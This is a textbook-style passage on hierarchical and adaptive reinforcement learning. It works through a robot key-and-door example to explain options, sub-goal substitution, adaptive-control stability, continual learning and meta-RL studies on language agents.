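In the key-and-door example, each success carried value back by only one move. In *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, Park, Frans and colleagues (2025) tested how far more experience would solve this problem. They used offline reinforcement learning, in which the agent learns only from recordings and doesn't act during training. For each of four simulated robot tasks, they generated up to one billion transitions, about 1,000 times the usual number. A transition is one recorded step, with the state, the action and the state that followed. In one task, a robot arm had to put eight cubes in place. Two others were versions of Lights Out, a puzzle in which pressing a button also switches the lights next to it. In the fourth, a humanoid robot had to walk through a giant maze.

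To remove other sources of difficulty, the team gave the agents exact positions instead of camera images and used test goals that resembled those in the recordings. Standard methods could solve versions with fewer objects using the same kind of recordings. Even so, none of the four standard methods solved all four tasks, and all of them failed completely on the cube task. Success rates often levelled off far below 100% as the data grew from one million transitions to one billion. Enlarging the network up to 35-fold, to 591 million parameters, helped on some tasks but did not solve the cube task.

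Park and colleagues blame the horizon, the number of steps over which an agent must act before the result is known. A one-step method such as Q-learning corrects each estimate towards another estimate, so errors near the end of the task pass back to earlier states and accumulate along the way. If each of 4,096 successive one-step updates added an error of 0.01 in the same direction, the value at the start would be wrong by about 41. With 64-step updates, the same task would need only 64 updates, and the error would be 0.64.

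To check this, they simulated a combination lock with 256 to 4,096 states in a row. In each state, the correct action moves the agent forward and the other sends it back to the first state. As the lock grew longer, the one-step learner's success fell faster than the 64-step learner's. Both learners matched their own training targets about equally well, but the one-step learner's estimates were much further from the true values, and the error grew with distance from the end. A designer who watches only the training error would therefore miss the problem.

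A long horizon also makes the policy harder to learn, even if the value estimates are perfect. The direction the humanoid should lean at a given moment depends on the layout of the whole maze when the goal is distant, but on much less when the goal is a few metres away.

Looking further ahead in each update, with the same network and training objective, raised success rates on many of the tasks. Adding an upper level that picks sub-goals helped on a different set of tasks, including the cubes. The team's own method, SHARSA, does both. Its upper level samples several sub-goals that the recorded behaviour tends to reach a fixed number of steps later, and picks the one with the highest estimated value. The lower level then imitates the recorded actions that led to such states. Only SHARSA and a close variant made real progress on all four tasks. No method reached 100% on all of them, and in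 some cases more data did not improve the result. The comparison leaves out methods that learn a world model, which might handle long horizons differently.

### Options

The standard way to describe a piece of a longer task is as an option. Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Temporal Structure*, define an option by three parts: a starting set, which lists the states where the agent may begin it, a policy, and a stopping rule, which gives the probability that it ends in each state. The robot's short route splits into two options:

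| Option | May start | Policy | Stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch the key | When the robot has no key | Walk to the key and pick it up | When the robot holds the key |
| Go through the door | When the robot holds the key | Walk to the door, open it and go on to the room | When the robot enters the room |

The upper level learns values for options in almost the same way as Q-learning learns values for single moves. Suppose option $o$ starts in state $S$, runs for $k$ steps and ends in state $S'$. The update is then

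$$Q(S,o) \leftarrow Q(S,o) + \alpha\left[R_1 + \gamma R_2 + \dots + \gamma^{k-1}R_k + \gamma^k \max_{o'} Q(S',o') - Q(S,o)\right]$$

The update discounts the rewards collected along the way as usual and multiplies the value of the next state by $\gamma^k$, where $k$ is the number of steps the option took. If $k=1$, this is ordinary Q-learning.

With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\gamma = 0.9$ as before, the value of "fetch the key" stays at zero after the first success, because it brought no reward and led to a state whose options still had no value. "Go through the door" takes four steps and brings a reward of 1 on the last, so its value rises to $0.5 \times 0.9^3 = 0.365$. On the second success, "fetch the key" takes three steps and leads to a state worth 0.365, so its value rises to $0.5 \times 0.9^3 \times 0.365 = 0.133$. Value therefore reaches the start after two successes, compared with seven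 for the one-step table.

| Successes so far | First move, one-step table | Fetch the key | Go through the door |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.365 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.133 | 0.547 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.266 | 0.638 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.432 | 0.706 |
| 7 | 0.004 | 0.498 | 0.723 |
| In the long run | 0.531 | 0.531 | 0.729 |

Options also make the first success easier to find. Botvinick, Niv and Barto (2009), in *Hierarchically organized behavior and its neural foundations*, use a search tree in which reaching the goal takes seven independent choices. Grouping the first four actions into one option and the last three into another leaves only two choices. If the robot chooses at random between four single moves and whichever option is available, it picks the right pair of options once in $5 \times 5$ attempts on average. At least one attempt in 25 therefore succeeds, compared with one in 16,384 using single moves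 alone.

That comparison assumes the robot already has the options. If it has to learn them, each one needs its own reward, such as 1 for holding the key. Random moves find the key once in $4^3 = 64$ attempts and, from there, find the room once in $4^4 = 256$. The two searches together take about 320 attempts on average, still far fewer than 16,384. Most of the saving comes from knowing that the key is worth reaching.

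Options also shorten planning. A world model can predict where each option will end and how much discounted reward the robot will collect along the way, so the robot can evaluate the short route with two predictions instead of seven. With fewer predictions in a row, the model's errors also have less chance to build up.

### Managers, workers and relabelled goals

A robot that must reach hundreds of places can't easily have a separate option for each, but a single goal-conditioned policy can cover them all. However, if the robot is rewarded only for reaching the specified goal, it gets no reward in most early runs and learns nothing from them.

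Hindsight relabelling gets around this by treating a place the agent did reach as though it had been the goal. The training program keeps the state, action and next state of each stored step, but replaces the original goal with one the agent reached at that step or later. It then recalculates the reward as 1 if the step reached the new goal and 0 if it didn't.

Suppose the operator sends the robot to the room and it ends up at the charging station. The run failed, but it is still a good example of how to reach the charging station, so with relabelling the robot is trained on it as if the charging station had been the goal.

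A goal-conditioned policy can serve as the lower level of a hierarchy. In feudal reinforcement learning, which Dayan and Hinton proposed in the early 1990s, a "manager" sets sub-goals for a "worker" and rewards the worker for reaching them. The manager works with a simplified description of the state, which for the robot might include its current room and whether it has the key, while the worker controls the wheels. Klissarov and colleagues point out that people can understand a plan such as "reach the stairs, then descend to the first floor" much more easily than a record of forces at the joints.

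Relabelling can mislead the manager, however. Suppose the manager picks the room as its next sub-goal, and the worker gets stuck at the locked door. After relabelling, the record looks as though the manager had chosen the door and the worker had reached it. This helps train the worker, but the manager doesn't learn from it that the room was out of reach. *Strict Subgoal Execution* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) argues that managers trained this way keep choosing sub-goals that don't work, and that they make many short decisions, which spreads the credit for a success over too many steps.

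Hwang and colleagues instead give the manager credit only for sub-goals that the worker reaches. A failed attempt ends the run and counts as zero. If the worker reached some waypoints before it failed, a second record credits the last one. In the robot's case, the manager would learn that the room failed as a sub-goal and that the square in front of the door is reachable. Punishing failure this way makes the manager cautious, so a separate exploration policy sends the agent to the final goal, the best sub-goal found so far or a little-visited area, each a third of the time.

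The researchers tested the method on nine simulated tasks against seven earlier methods. In the hardest task involving keys, a four-legged robot had to collect two keys before going to its goal. Nobody told it that the keys were sub-goals, though its state recorded which keys it held. After about three million training steps, it completed the task in three upper-level decisions, one for each key and one for the goal. The earlier methods largely failed on the tasks with keys. When the researchers put hindsight relabelling back into the upper level, or stored that level's experience in the ordinary way, their method failed to learn the two-key task.

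This is good evidence that the manager needs accurate records of failure. It is weaker evidence about how the complete method compares with others, because Hwang and colleagues tuned the settings for their own method and ran the others with the original code. The method also requires the designer to know the space of possible sub-goals, such as positions on a map, which is reasonable for a walking robot but not for every task.

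### Finding sub-goals

When nobody can supply such a space, or when it is too large to search, the agent has to work out which states make good sub-goals.

One approach is to look for bottlenecks, states that an agent has to pass through to get from one large region to another, such as a doorway between two rooms. An early method gives a state a high score if it appears often in successful runs and seldom in unsuccessful ones. The score is a product with one factor for each run, so a state missing from even one successful run scores zero. The key would therefore score zero once the robot had succeeded by the detour. Other methods build a network of states and look for the smallest set of connections that separates the start from the goal, or for states that lie on many shortest paths. Bottlenecks are easy to interpret and often useful for many tasks in the same building, but finding them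 requires enough experience to build the network.

Spectral methods use the same kind of network to calculate patterns that change slowly from each state to its neighbours, such as one that rises gradually from the east end of a building to the west end. An option that follows such a pattern carries the agent far from where it started. This helps the agent explore and requires no successful runs, although a distant state isn't necessarily useful.

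Methods based on empowerment look for behaviour that gives the agent control over what happens next. A common version trains a set of skills together with a second network that predicts, from the resulting states, which skill the agent was using. The agent earns reward when the prediction is correct, so its skills come to have clearly different effects. These methods don't need reward from the task either. But a robot could satisfy this objective by learning to stop in eight corners, without ever touching the key.

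A language model can use general knowledge, such as that locked doors need keys, to suggest sub-goals. *MIRA* (Nourzad and Joe-Wong, 2026) collects such suggestions before training and stores them in a memory graph, alongside the agent's own best attempts. The agent queries the model again only when the memory has offered no useful guidance for several runs in a row. A filter rejects a new suggestion if the model gave it a low probability, or if repeated queries produce different answers. The filter won't catch an error that the model makes confidently every time.

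Nourzad and Joe-Wong deal with the remaining errors by phasing out the advice. The usual policy-gradient update uses an advantage $A$, which estimates how much better an action was than average. They replace $A$ with $\eta A + \xi U$, where $U$ measures how closely the action matches useful entries in memory. During training, $\eta$ rises to 1 and $\xi$ falls to 0, so the final policy depends on the real reward. They report returns similar to those of methods that consult a language model constantly, with far fewer queries during training.

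An agent can learn which sub-goals depend on which others, instead of looking for single sub-goals. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Targeted Causal Interventions* (Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a game in which a craftsman needs wood and stone to make a pickaxe. Once the agent has learned to collect stone, it deliberately collects some and checks which other sub-goals can now be achieved. It starts these tests with the sub-goals that seem to matter most for the final goal. The method assumes that the agent never loses what it has acquired, which wouldn't hold for a robot that can drop a key.

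### Replacing a sub-goal that fails

Once an agent has several options, it can replace one that has stopped working. This is sub-goal substitution. Suppose the robot has a third option, "take the detour", and one day the lock jams. The robot has fetched the key as usual and now stands in front of the door, two steps past the place where it picked the key up. Substitution then takes three steps:

1. The current option ends or the upper level interrupts it. "Go through the door" stops only when the robot enters the room, so without a time limit or an interruption the robot would push at the door forever.
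2. The upper level compares the options that can start in the present state. "Fetch the key" isn't available because the robot already has the key. Going back to the start and taking the detour would require $5 + 12 = 17$ steps and is worth $0.9^{16} = 0.185$.
3. The option with the highest value takes over. The robot now heads for a different sub-goal, while its final goal, the room, stays the same.

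The second step works only if the upper level's estimates reflect the jam. Before the jam, the room was two steps from this square, so the stored value of the door option here is still 0.9. A robot that relies on stored values will therefore choose the door again. Suppose it gives up after eight tries at the handle, which together count as one failed attempt. If the update treats a failed attempt as a dead end worth zero, as Hwang and colleagues do in training, the stored value halves each time, and the robot takes the detour after three failures. If the update treats it as eight lost steps followed by another chance, the value falls by only 28% each time, and the robot takes the detour after five. A planning robot that has corrected its world model can switch at once.

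Delay is costly even with correct estimates. If the robot turns back immediately, its prospects are worth 0.185. If it first has to finish eight useless tries, they are worth $0.9^{24} = 0.08$. So it seems best to let the upper level reconsider at every step. Liu and Jing (2026), in *On Semi-Markov Suboptimality in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, studied when this is true. They distinguish the loss from running options to the end after training from the loss caused by training the upper level for that way of acting. In a small grid where every step costs 1, they calculated the expected return for each combination:

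| Upper level trained for | Runs each option to its end | Can choose again at every step |
|---|---|---|
| Running options to the end | −12 | −11 |
| Choosing again at every step | −14 | −8 |

Letting the existing upper level revise its sub-goals saves one step, and training it with revision allowed saves three more. The worst result comes from training the agent to act one way and then running it the other way, a mistake a designer could easily make by accident.

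Their simulations show the same pattern in some settings and little effect in others. In a four-room grid where a third of moves could slip in a random direction, agents with eight options needed 28.9 steps on average when they ran every option to its end, and 23.4 when they could reconsider. Agents trained to reconsider needed 16.8. On one randomised robot task, reconsidering raised the success rate from 49% to 72%, but on three others it added only two to three percentage points. Liu and Jing prove that reconsidering at every step can't hurt in a two-level hierarchy whose upper level has learned the best policy for its original way of acting. It can hurt in hierarchies with more levels, because the lower levels may be optimising for different rewards.

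An agent can also avoid a weak sub-goal before failing at it again. In Hwang and colleagues' method, the agent plans over a map of waypoints and treats a connection as longer if it has often failed near the end point. It multiplies the connection's length by 5 times the failure rate, or by 1 if that is larger. If every step from the key to the room had the same failure rate, the robot would switch to the detour once that rate passed 45%, because those four steps would then count as more than nine and the whole door route as more than the detour's 12. The agent still takes a risky connection if there is no other route.

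Whether a substitute exists depends on how the sub-goals fit together. Khorasani and colleagues call a sub-goal an OR sub-goal if any one of several earlier results is enough to reach it, and an AND sub-goal if it requires all of them. The robot can reach the room through the door or by the detour, so if the lock jams, it can still take the detour. The craftsman's pickaxe requires both wood and stone, so an agent that runs out of stone can't use more wood instead. It can only look for another source of stone or another tool. To predict what a blocked agent will do next, an observer therefore has to know its alternatives.

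### Steering a sequence model from inside

A network can contain something like options that no designer put there. Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning*, trained sequence models, the family of networks that includes language models, to predict the next action in recordings of expert agents. The experts visited coloured places in a set order, either by moving on a grid or by controlling a simulated four-legged robot. The recordings did not include the experts' goals.

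A simple classifier could nevertheless read the expert's current sub-goal from the grid model's internal activity. The researchers then trained a small controller for each colour, which made the model head for that colour by changing the activity in its middle layers. By switching these controllers on in the right order, they could get the model to complete sequences that were longer than those in its training and in new orders.

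In that test the researchers chose the controllers by hand. They then built a second network, the metacontroller, to do it. At each step it proposes a code $\tilde z_t$ for a new controller and sets a switch $\beta_t$ between 0 and 1:

$$z_t = \beta_t \tilde z_t + (1-\beta_t) z_{t-1}$$

The old controller stays in place when $\beta_t$ is near 0, and a new one takes over when it is near 1. The metacontroller learned by helping the unchanged sequence model predict the recorded actions, with a penalty on how much information it passed along. It never received labels for the sub-goals, but its switches lined up almost perfectly with the moments when the expert moved to a new sub-goal. In effect, it learned a set of options with their stopping rules, although its codes are lists of numbers without readable names.

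The last stage used reinforcement learning on harder tasks, where the agent received a reward only after visiting every place in the right order. For comparison, the researchers fine-tuned the sequence model directly with GRPO, a policy-gradient method often used for language models. Random variation in single actions had about a one-in-a-million chance of completing a task, so a million training runs would contain about one success, and GRPO learned nothing. When the researchers instead used the reward to train a policy that chose the metacontroller's codes, the success rate became high on both the grid and the four-legged robot. CompILE, an earlier hierarchical method, also failed within a million runs.

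Kobayashi and colleagues warn against reading too much into the size of this advantage. They designed the tasks as sequences of sub-goals, and the recordings contained many examples of each part. They also used small models that they trained themselves. It is still unclear whether the method would help a language model with mathematics or programming, where the useful parts of a task are harder to identify.

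### Does hierarchy help only with exploration?

One view is that hierarchy helps mainly by improving exploration. An agent that commits to fetching the key reaches places that random single moves almost never reach. On this view, an agent without a hierarchy should be able to learn just as well once its experience contains enough successes.

Some of the evidence supports this. Liu and Jing found that agents learned less effectively if they reconsidered their options at every step from the start of training. Running options to the end while collecting experience worked better, even if the agent could reconsider them later. In the experiments by Kobayashi and colleagues, GRPO also failed because it did not find successes.

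The horizon experiments are the best evidence that sub-goals help with more than exploration. Park and colleagues gave every method the same recordings, so no agent had to explore, and sub-goals still helped. On the cubes, plain imitation failed completely, while a version that first chose a sub-goal had some success. Kobayashi and colleagues also tested a version of their metacontroller that had to pick a new code at every step. It began with a comparatively high success rate, so it was exploring well, but it didn't learn from its successes because the credit was spread over too many decisions.

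Exploration therefore can't be the whole explanation. But sub-goals aren't always necessary either, because on many of Park and colleagues' tasks, looking further ahead in each update was enough, without any upper level. A designer whose agent almost never succeeds should first look for better exploration. If the agent already has plenty of successful examples and still stops improving, shortening the horizon is more promising.

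### What a hierarchy costs

Fixed options can exclude the best policy. Suppose the robot's "fetch the key" option has learned a wandering path that takes nine steps instead of three. The door route then takes 13 steps, one more than the detour, so the upper level picks the detour. The seven-step route still exists, but no combination of the robot's options follows it. Klissarov and colleagues give the example of a door-opening skill that fails when a door sticks and needs a push and a jiggle. Letting the upper level choose single moves as well as options makes the best policy possible again, but it also makes the search larger.

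Levels that learn at the same time can interfere with each other. If a failed attempt to "fetch the key" earns nothing, the door route is worth 0.53 times the option's success rate, which is less than the detour's 0.31 when that rate is below 59%. An upper level that always takes the option with the highest value would then stop using "fetch the key" while it still needs practice. If other training later improved the option, the upper level's estimate would be out of date.

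The metacontroller also failed when Kobayashi and colleagues trained the sequence model along with it. In most settings, it switched once at the very beginning and then kept the same controller for the whole run, and reinforcement learning on top of this almost never succeeded. Keeping the lower level fixed solved the problem, and one of Liu and Jing's training schedules similarly finishes training the lower levels before the upper one. But a fixed lower level can't improve the options it offers, so the best policy may again be excluded.

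Finally, finding a hierarchy can take more experience and computation than solving the task without one. The robot needed only about 320 attempts to learn its two options because somebody had already identified the key as important. If it had to learn options for 50 candidate sub-goals, at 400 attempts each, it would need 20,000 attempts, more than the 16,384 it takes on average to find the short route by chance. Learning the options would therefore take more attempts than it saves on a single task, but the robot would need fewer in total if the same options also served a second task of the same length.

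## Letting the agent adjust when conditions change

The robot could replace its blocked sub-goal only once its estimates reflected the jammed lock. An agent that runs for months will meet many such changes, as batteries weaken, loads get heavier and people move the furniture.

A running agent's estimates of the world, its way of acting (its policy) and its objective can all change. Its estimates change when it learns that the door no longer opens, and its policy changes when it takes the detour. Its objective would change if it gave up on the room and settled for holding the key. In self-recalibration, the agent adjusts its own estimates, memory or policy, and it should not change its objective. An operator may change the objective on purpose, as when cats came and went in the feeding task. The objective may also change gradually over a long run, which is called goal drift and is covered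 in later sections.

### Controllers that tune themselves

Control engineers worked on this problem before reinforcement learning existed as a field. In the 1950s they wanted autopilots for fast aircraft, whose flight conditions varied so much that a controller with fixed settings worked in only a small part of the range. In *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning*, Annaswamy and Fradkov (2021) quote a 1957 definition of an adaptive control system as one that monitors its own performance and adjusts its parameters to improve it.

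In the model-reference design, the engineer specifies how an ideal system would respond, and the controller adjusts its settings until the real system matches. Suppose the robot should move at exactly the requested speed $r$. The controller sends the wheels the command $\theta r$, and they deliver a fraction $g$ of it. Without a load, $g = 1$ and the right setting is $\theta = 1$. A heavy load lowers $g$ to 0.5, so the robot moves at half speed. The speed error is $e = g\theta r - r$, and the MIT rule of 1958 moves $\theta$ in the direction that shrinks the squared error. In discrete steps, with the unknown $g$ absorbed into the adjustment gain $k$, the rule is

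$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - k\,e\,r$$

With $k = 1$ and $r = 1$, the error starts at −0.5 and halves at every step, while $\theta$ rises from 1 to 1.5, then to 1.75, and approaches 2. The controller changes only how it acts and never estimates the load.

A self-tuning controller first estimates the system, then calculates its settings from that estimate. If a command of 1 produces a speed of 0.5, it estimates $g = 0.5$ and immediately sets $\theta = 1/0.5 = 2$. The robot's estimates change, and its behavior changes as a result. The two designs overlap in practice. *Adaptive Control* (2024) traces the term "self-tuning" to a 1973 paper by Åström and Wittenmark, and notes that their minimum-variance controller estimates its own settings directly. In both designs, the objective, here the requested speed, comes from outside and stays fixed.

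Vernade, Eberhard and colleagues (2026) combine this older approach with reinforcement learning in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control*. In Half-Cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, a learned policy makes the high-level decisions and model-reference controllers handle the joints. They report that the combination runs well and keeps adapting when the low-level dynamics change. The division also seems sensible for a robot, which shouldn't have to relearn the way to the room because a wheel has worn.

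### How adjustment can cause instability

In the speed example, each correction multiplies the error by $1 - kgr^2$. With the heavy load, this factor is 0.5 at a requested speed of 1, so the error halves each time. At a speed of 2 it is −1, so the robot alternates between too slow and too fast and never settles. At a speed of 3 it is −3.5, and the error grows from −1.5 to 5.25 to −18.4. An engineer who tested the robot only at walking pace would see it adapt well and miss the instability at higher speeds.

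Delay makes this worse. If each correction uses the error from one step earlier, the adjustment becomes unstable once $kgr^2$ exceeds 1 rather than 2, which happens at a speed of about 1.4. Annaswamy and Fradkov describe the same weakness in the MIT rule, which can become unstable when the adjustment lags behind the measurement.

From the 1960s, engineers looked for adjustment rules they could prove stable. The usual tool is a Lyapunov function, a number that is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and never rises as the system runs. The squared error serves as one here as long as $kgr^2$ stays between 0 and 2. One way to keep it in that range is to divide each correction by $1 + r^2$. With $k = 1$ and $g = 0.5$, the multiplier stays between 0.5 and 1 at every speed, so the error always shrinks.

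Such proofs hold only for the engineer's model of the system. On November 15, 1967, an X-15 rocket plane with an adaptive controller crashed. In lecture slides on the history of the field, Hovakimyan attributes the crash to a controller that was stable but not robust. In the early 1980s Rohrs and colleagues showed that adaptive controllers with stability proofs could fail when the real system had small disturbances or fast dynamics that the model left out. Engineers responded by modifying the adjustment rules, or by making sure the commands varied enough to keep the estimates accurate.

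The self-tuning robot needs varied commands to estimate $g$ accurately. Suppose its speed sensor can be off by 0.01 either way. With a command of 1, the estimate of $g$ is off by at most 0.01. With a command of 0.01, the estimate can fall between −0.5 and 1.5, and a negative estimate would make the controller drive the wheels backwards.

Steady running can also hide a growing error. Åström, in *Bursting Phenomena in Adaptive Control*, shows a system whose error stays small for long periods and then occasionally jumps. His simple example has a constant push $a$ that the controller's model omits. If the controller cancels the motion it predicts, the next error is

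$$y_{t+1} = (\theta_0 - \theta)\,y_t + a$$

where $\theta_0$ is the true parameter and $\theta$ the estimate. The estimator attributes the leftover push to $\theta$ and keeps raising it. Nothing looks wrong until $\theta_0 - \theta$ falls below −1, when the error starts to swing back and forth and grow. The large swings carry plenty of information, so the estimate quickly returns to a safe value and the slow drift begins again.

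Anderson writes in *Failures of Adaptive Control Theory* that an estimate obtained under one controller may be valid only for a limited range of controllers. If a controller sharply changes its behaviour after learning about a system, it may therefore rely on an estimate that no longer applies. Reinforcement learning agents have the same problem when an updated policy takes them into states where their estimates are poor.

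### How fast to learn

For a reinforcement learning agent, the learning rate $\alpha$ corresponds to the gain $k$. Suppose the robot stores one value per route and, after each trip, moves the value of the route it took towards the return from the whole trip. The door route starts at 0.53 and the detour at 0.31. The door then jams, and a failed attempt to use it ends the trip with a return of zero.

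Each failure multiplies the door route's value by $1-\alpha$. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the value after five failures is $0.9^6 \times 0.9^5 = 0.9^{11}$, which equals the detour's value, so the detour has the higher value only after the sixth failure. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the door route's value falls to 0.27 after one failure, and the robot switches to the detour.

But a fast learner also reacts to chance failures. Suppose a working lock sticks on 5% of trips. The door route is then worth $0.95 \times 0.53 = 0.50$ on average, which is still clearly better than the detour.

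| Learning rate | Failures in a row before the robot switches | Average trips before a working lock fails that many times in a row |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 6 | about 67 million |
| 0.2 | 3 | about 8,400 |
| 0.3 | 2 | 420 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 20 |

Failures separated by a success can also trigger a switch, so false switches are somewhat more common than the last column suggests. Even so, a rate of 0.2 or 0.3 looks better than either extreme. The right rate depends on how often the lock sticks compared with how often it breaks, and the designer may not know either frequency.

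A false switch can also become permanent, because once the robot prefers the detour, it gets no new evidence about the door. If it picks a route at random on one trip in ten, it tries the door on one trip in 20. At a learning rate of 0.5, one success raises the door's value from 0.27 to 0.40, and the robot goes back to using it. At a learning rate of 0.1, the door needs two successes after its six failures, which takes about 40 trips. In 1960 the control theorist Feldbaum described this as the dual task of control, in which the controller has to probe the system to learn about it while acting cautiously enough to keep it stable.

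Some algorithms lower the learning rate over time so that the estimate becomes the average of everything seen so far. This works well in a world that never changes, but after 100 successful trips the robot would need 70 failures to switch, and after 1,000 successes it would need 694.

A robot with a world model can do better by estimating directly whether the lock has broken. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the lock has jammed for good, and a working lock sticks on 5% of tries, independently each time. The probability of a permanent jam is then 17% after one failed try, 80% after two, and 99% after three. From the door, turning back to take the detour is worth 0.185. Trying again is worth 0.305 after two failures and 0.175 after three, counting the chance that the robot has to turn back anyway. The robot should therefore try the handle up to three times before leaving. It would abandon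 a working door only once in 8,000 trips, and it would discover a broken one on the first trip.

All of these methods change the robot's estimates, and the choice of route follows. None of them changes the reward for reaching the room.

### Continued training and its two failures

The simplest way to keep a neural network up to date is to keep training it, which researchers call continual learning. This can fail if the network loses what it learned earlier or becomes unable to learn anything new.

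Forgetting happens because a network uses the same weights for many situations. Suppose the robot works in buildings A and B, and the network calculates the value of the door route as $w + a$ in the first and $w + b$ in the second. At the start, $w = 0.53$ and both $a$ and $b$ are 0. Then the lock in building B jams, and the robot trains only there. Every correction changes $w$ and $b$ by the same amount. By the time the predicted value in building B reaches zero, $w$ has fallen to 0.27 and $b$ to −0.27. The predicted value of the door route in building A has therefore also fallen to 0.27, which is less than the detour's value, so the robot avoids a door that still works. A table with a separate entry for each building wouldn't have this problem, but it also couldn't apply what the robot learned in one building to another.

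A common remedy is to mix recordings of earlier experience into the training. Recordings from building A would keep its value at 0.53. But old recordings from building B show the door opening, and training on those would teach the robot something that is no longer true. The designer therefore has to decide which recordings are still valid, and this is hard when nobody has announced the change. Another remedy is to penalise changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks, although this makes new tasks harder to learn.

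The second failure is loss of plasticity, in which a network that has trained for a long time learns new tasks more slowly than a fresh one would. One cause involves a common type of network unit that outputs its input if the input is positive and zero otherwise. If training pushes the unit's input below zero in every situation the agent now meets, the unit always outputs zero. Small changes to its weights then don't affect the result, so training has no signal for adjusting them. As more units become inactive, less of the network is available for learning. Large weights can cause a similar problem because an ordinary update changes them relatively little. Engineers can give inactive units new random weights or keep weights from growing too large.

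Forgetting and loss of plasticity require different tests. Researchers can detect forgetting by testing the robot again in building A. They can detect lost plasticity by training both the old network and a newly initialised one on building C and comparing how fast they learn.

Continued training can change everything the weights encode, including the policy's learned goal. The policy may come to target some new regularity, such as following the cleaning cart, even if the reward code stays the same. This makes continued training harder to check than a method that changes only one estimate.

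### Learning how to adapt

Meta-reinforcement learning moves the slow training to an earlier stage. An outer loop trains the agent across many tasks to perform well after some experience of each one. In the inner loop, the agent adapts while working on a single task. In a widely used version, the policy takes the history of recent actions and rewards as input, so the agent adapts as that history changes, without any change to its weights.

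The outer loop might cover thousands of buildings, with a working lock in 40% of them. The robot visits each building three times, and the lock's condition doesn't change between visits. If the robot finds the lock jammed, it goes back and takes the detour, arriving after 23 steps, for a value of 0.10. On a single visit, going to the door is worth $0.4 \times 0.53 + 0.6 \times 0.10 = 0.27$, less than the detour's 0.31, so the robot should never try the door if only the first visit counts.

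With three visits, testing the lock is worthwhile. The robot loses 0.04 on average on the first visit, but it can then take the better route on each later visit, which makes those visits worth 0.40 instead of 0.31, a gain of 0.09 each. Training across buildings should therefore produce a robot that tests the lock on its first visit and remembers the result, without anyone rewarding it for curiosity. If the designer gives later visits less weight, testing the lock is still worthwhile as long as each visit has more than about 0.36 times the weight of the one before.

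The inner loop changes the agent's memory, and with it the robot's estimate of the lock and its choice of route, but not the weights or the reward. In a language-model agent, however, both the memory and the objective are text, so a mistaken note about what the task requires could change what the agent tries to achieve on its next attempt, even with frozen weights.

### Language-model agents that learn from failed attempts

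*Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, December 2025) applied this to a small open language model, Qwen3-4B. The method, LaMer, gives the agent up to three attempts at each task. After a failure, the agent writes a reflection on what went wrong and reads it before trying again. Training credits each action with rewards from the current attempt and later ones. Later rewards are multiplied by a discount factor for each attempt of delay, the same factor that determined whether the robot should test the lock.

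The three main tasks were Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes into place; MineSweeper; and Webshop, in which the agent has to find and buy a suitable product on a simulated website. The best competing method was GiGPO, which trains the same model by ordinary reinforcement learning on single attempts. The numbers are the percentages of tasks solved within one, two or three attempts.

| Task | Method | One attempt | Two | Three |
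|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | GiGPO | 41.6 | 43.6 | 44.1 |
| Sokoban | LaMer | 42.4 | 52.0 | 55.9 |
| MineSweeper | GiGPO | 52.0 | 54.9 | 55.1 |
| MineSweeper | LaMer | 44.1 | 66.4 | 74.4 |
| Webshop | GiGPO | 73.4 | 74.6 | 75.2 |
| Webshop | LaMer | 67.8 | 84.4 | 89.1 |

Without training, the prompted model solved at most 13% of tasks within three attempts. LaMer's advantage after three attempts is 12 points on Sokoban, 19 on MineSweeper and 14 on Webshop (the paper's abstract swaps the last two). But LaMer does worse than GiGPO on the first attempt at MineSweeper and Webshop. On this evidence, ordinary training would be the better choice for a task that allows only one try, such as sending an email or cutting a piece of metal.

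The two methods trained on the same number of attempts, but LaMer took about twice as long because its attempts had to run one after another. In a test with household chores described in text, LaMer succeeded 81% and 50% of the time on two kinds of chore left out of training, compared with 58% and 36% for ordinary reinforcement learning. An agent that kept only its reflections solved more MineSweeper boards (80.5%) than one that also kept a full record of its attempts (74.4%).

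In February 2026, Lin, Zhu and colleagues set a harder test in *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL*. They trained Qwen3-8B on five games, including Wordle, Blackjack and MineSweeper, and tested it on two games that were not in its training, a maze in which the agent sees only its immediate surroundings and the code-breaking game Mastermind. The agent again had three attempts and could see all its earlier moves, but nobody told it to reflect.

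| Success on the third attempt | Untrained model | Ordinary reinforcement learning | Trained across attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 22% | 45% | 55% |
| Mastermind | 27% | 21% | 59% |

Ordinary training made the model worse at Mastermind than no training at all. ORBIT, the method of Lin and colleagues, also led the agent to explore more after a failure. In the second attempt it visited 4.7 new places on average, compared with 4.1 after ordinary training and 1.6 without training. ORBIT's lead over ordinary training is small here, so much of its advantage probably comes from making better use of what the agent found. A larger, 14-billion-parameter version matched GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model of the time. When comparing model sizes, the researchers chose the training checkpoint with the best third-attempt score, so the result looks somewhat better than a user should expect.

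Both studies keep the task fixed from one attempt to the next, so they show that an agent can work out an unfamiliar task, but not that it can notice when a familiar one has changed. For example, an agent whose memory records two successes at the door might trust that record for too long after the lock jams. Lin and colleagues describe continual learning through weight updates as an open problem.

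### Memory at two time scales

A transcript of every attempt takes more computing resources to use as it grows. *METTA* (Najar, Hasani and colleagues, October 2026) proposed dividing the memory in two. One part tracks the current attempt, and the other stores a short summary of each completed attempt. The policy looks up the summaries that seem most relevant.

The memory for the current attempt is itself a small network, whose weights change at every step even during testing. The rest of the agent's weights stay frozen. In its simplest form, with a single number $M$ as the memory and $v$ as the new information, the update is

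$$M \leftarrow M + \eta\,(v - M)$$

This has the same form as the robot's correction of a stored value, except that the outer loop learns the rate $\eta$ across many tasks instead of the designer setting it by hand. At the start of each attempt, this memory returns to its initial weights and only the summaries carry over.

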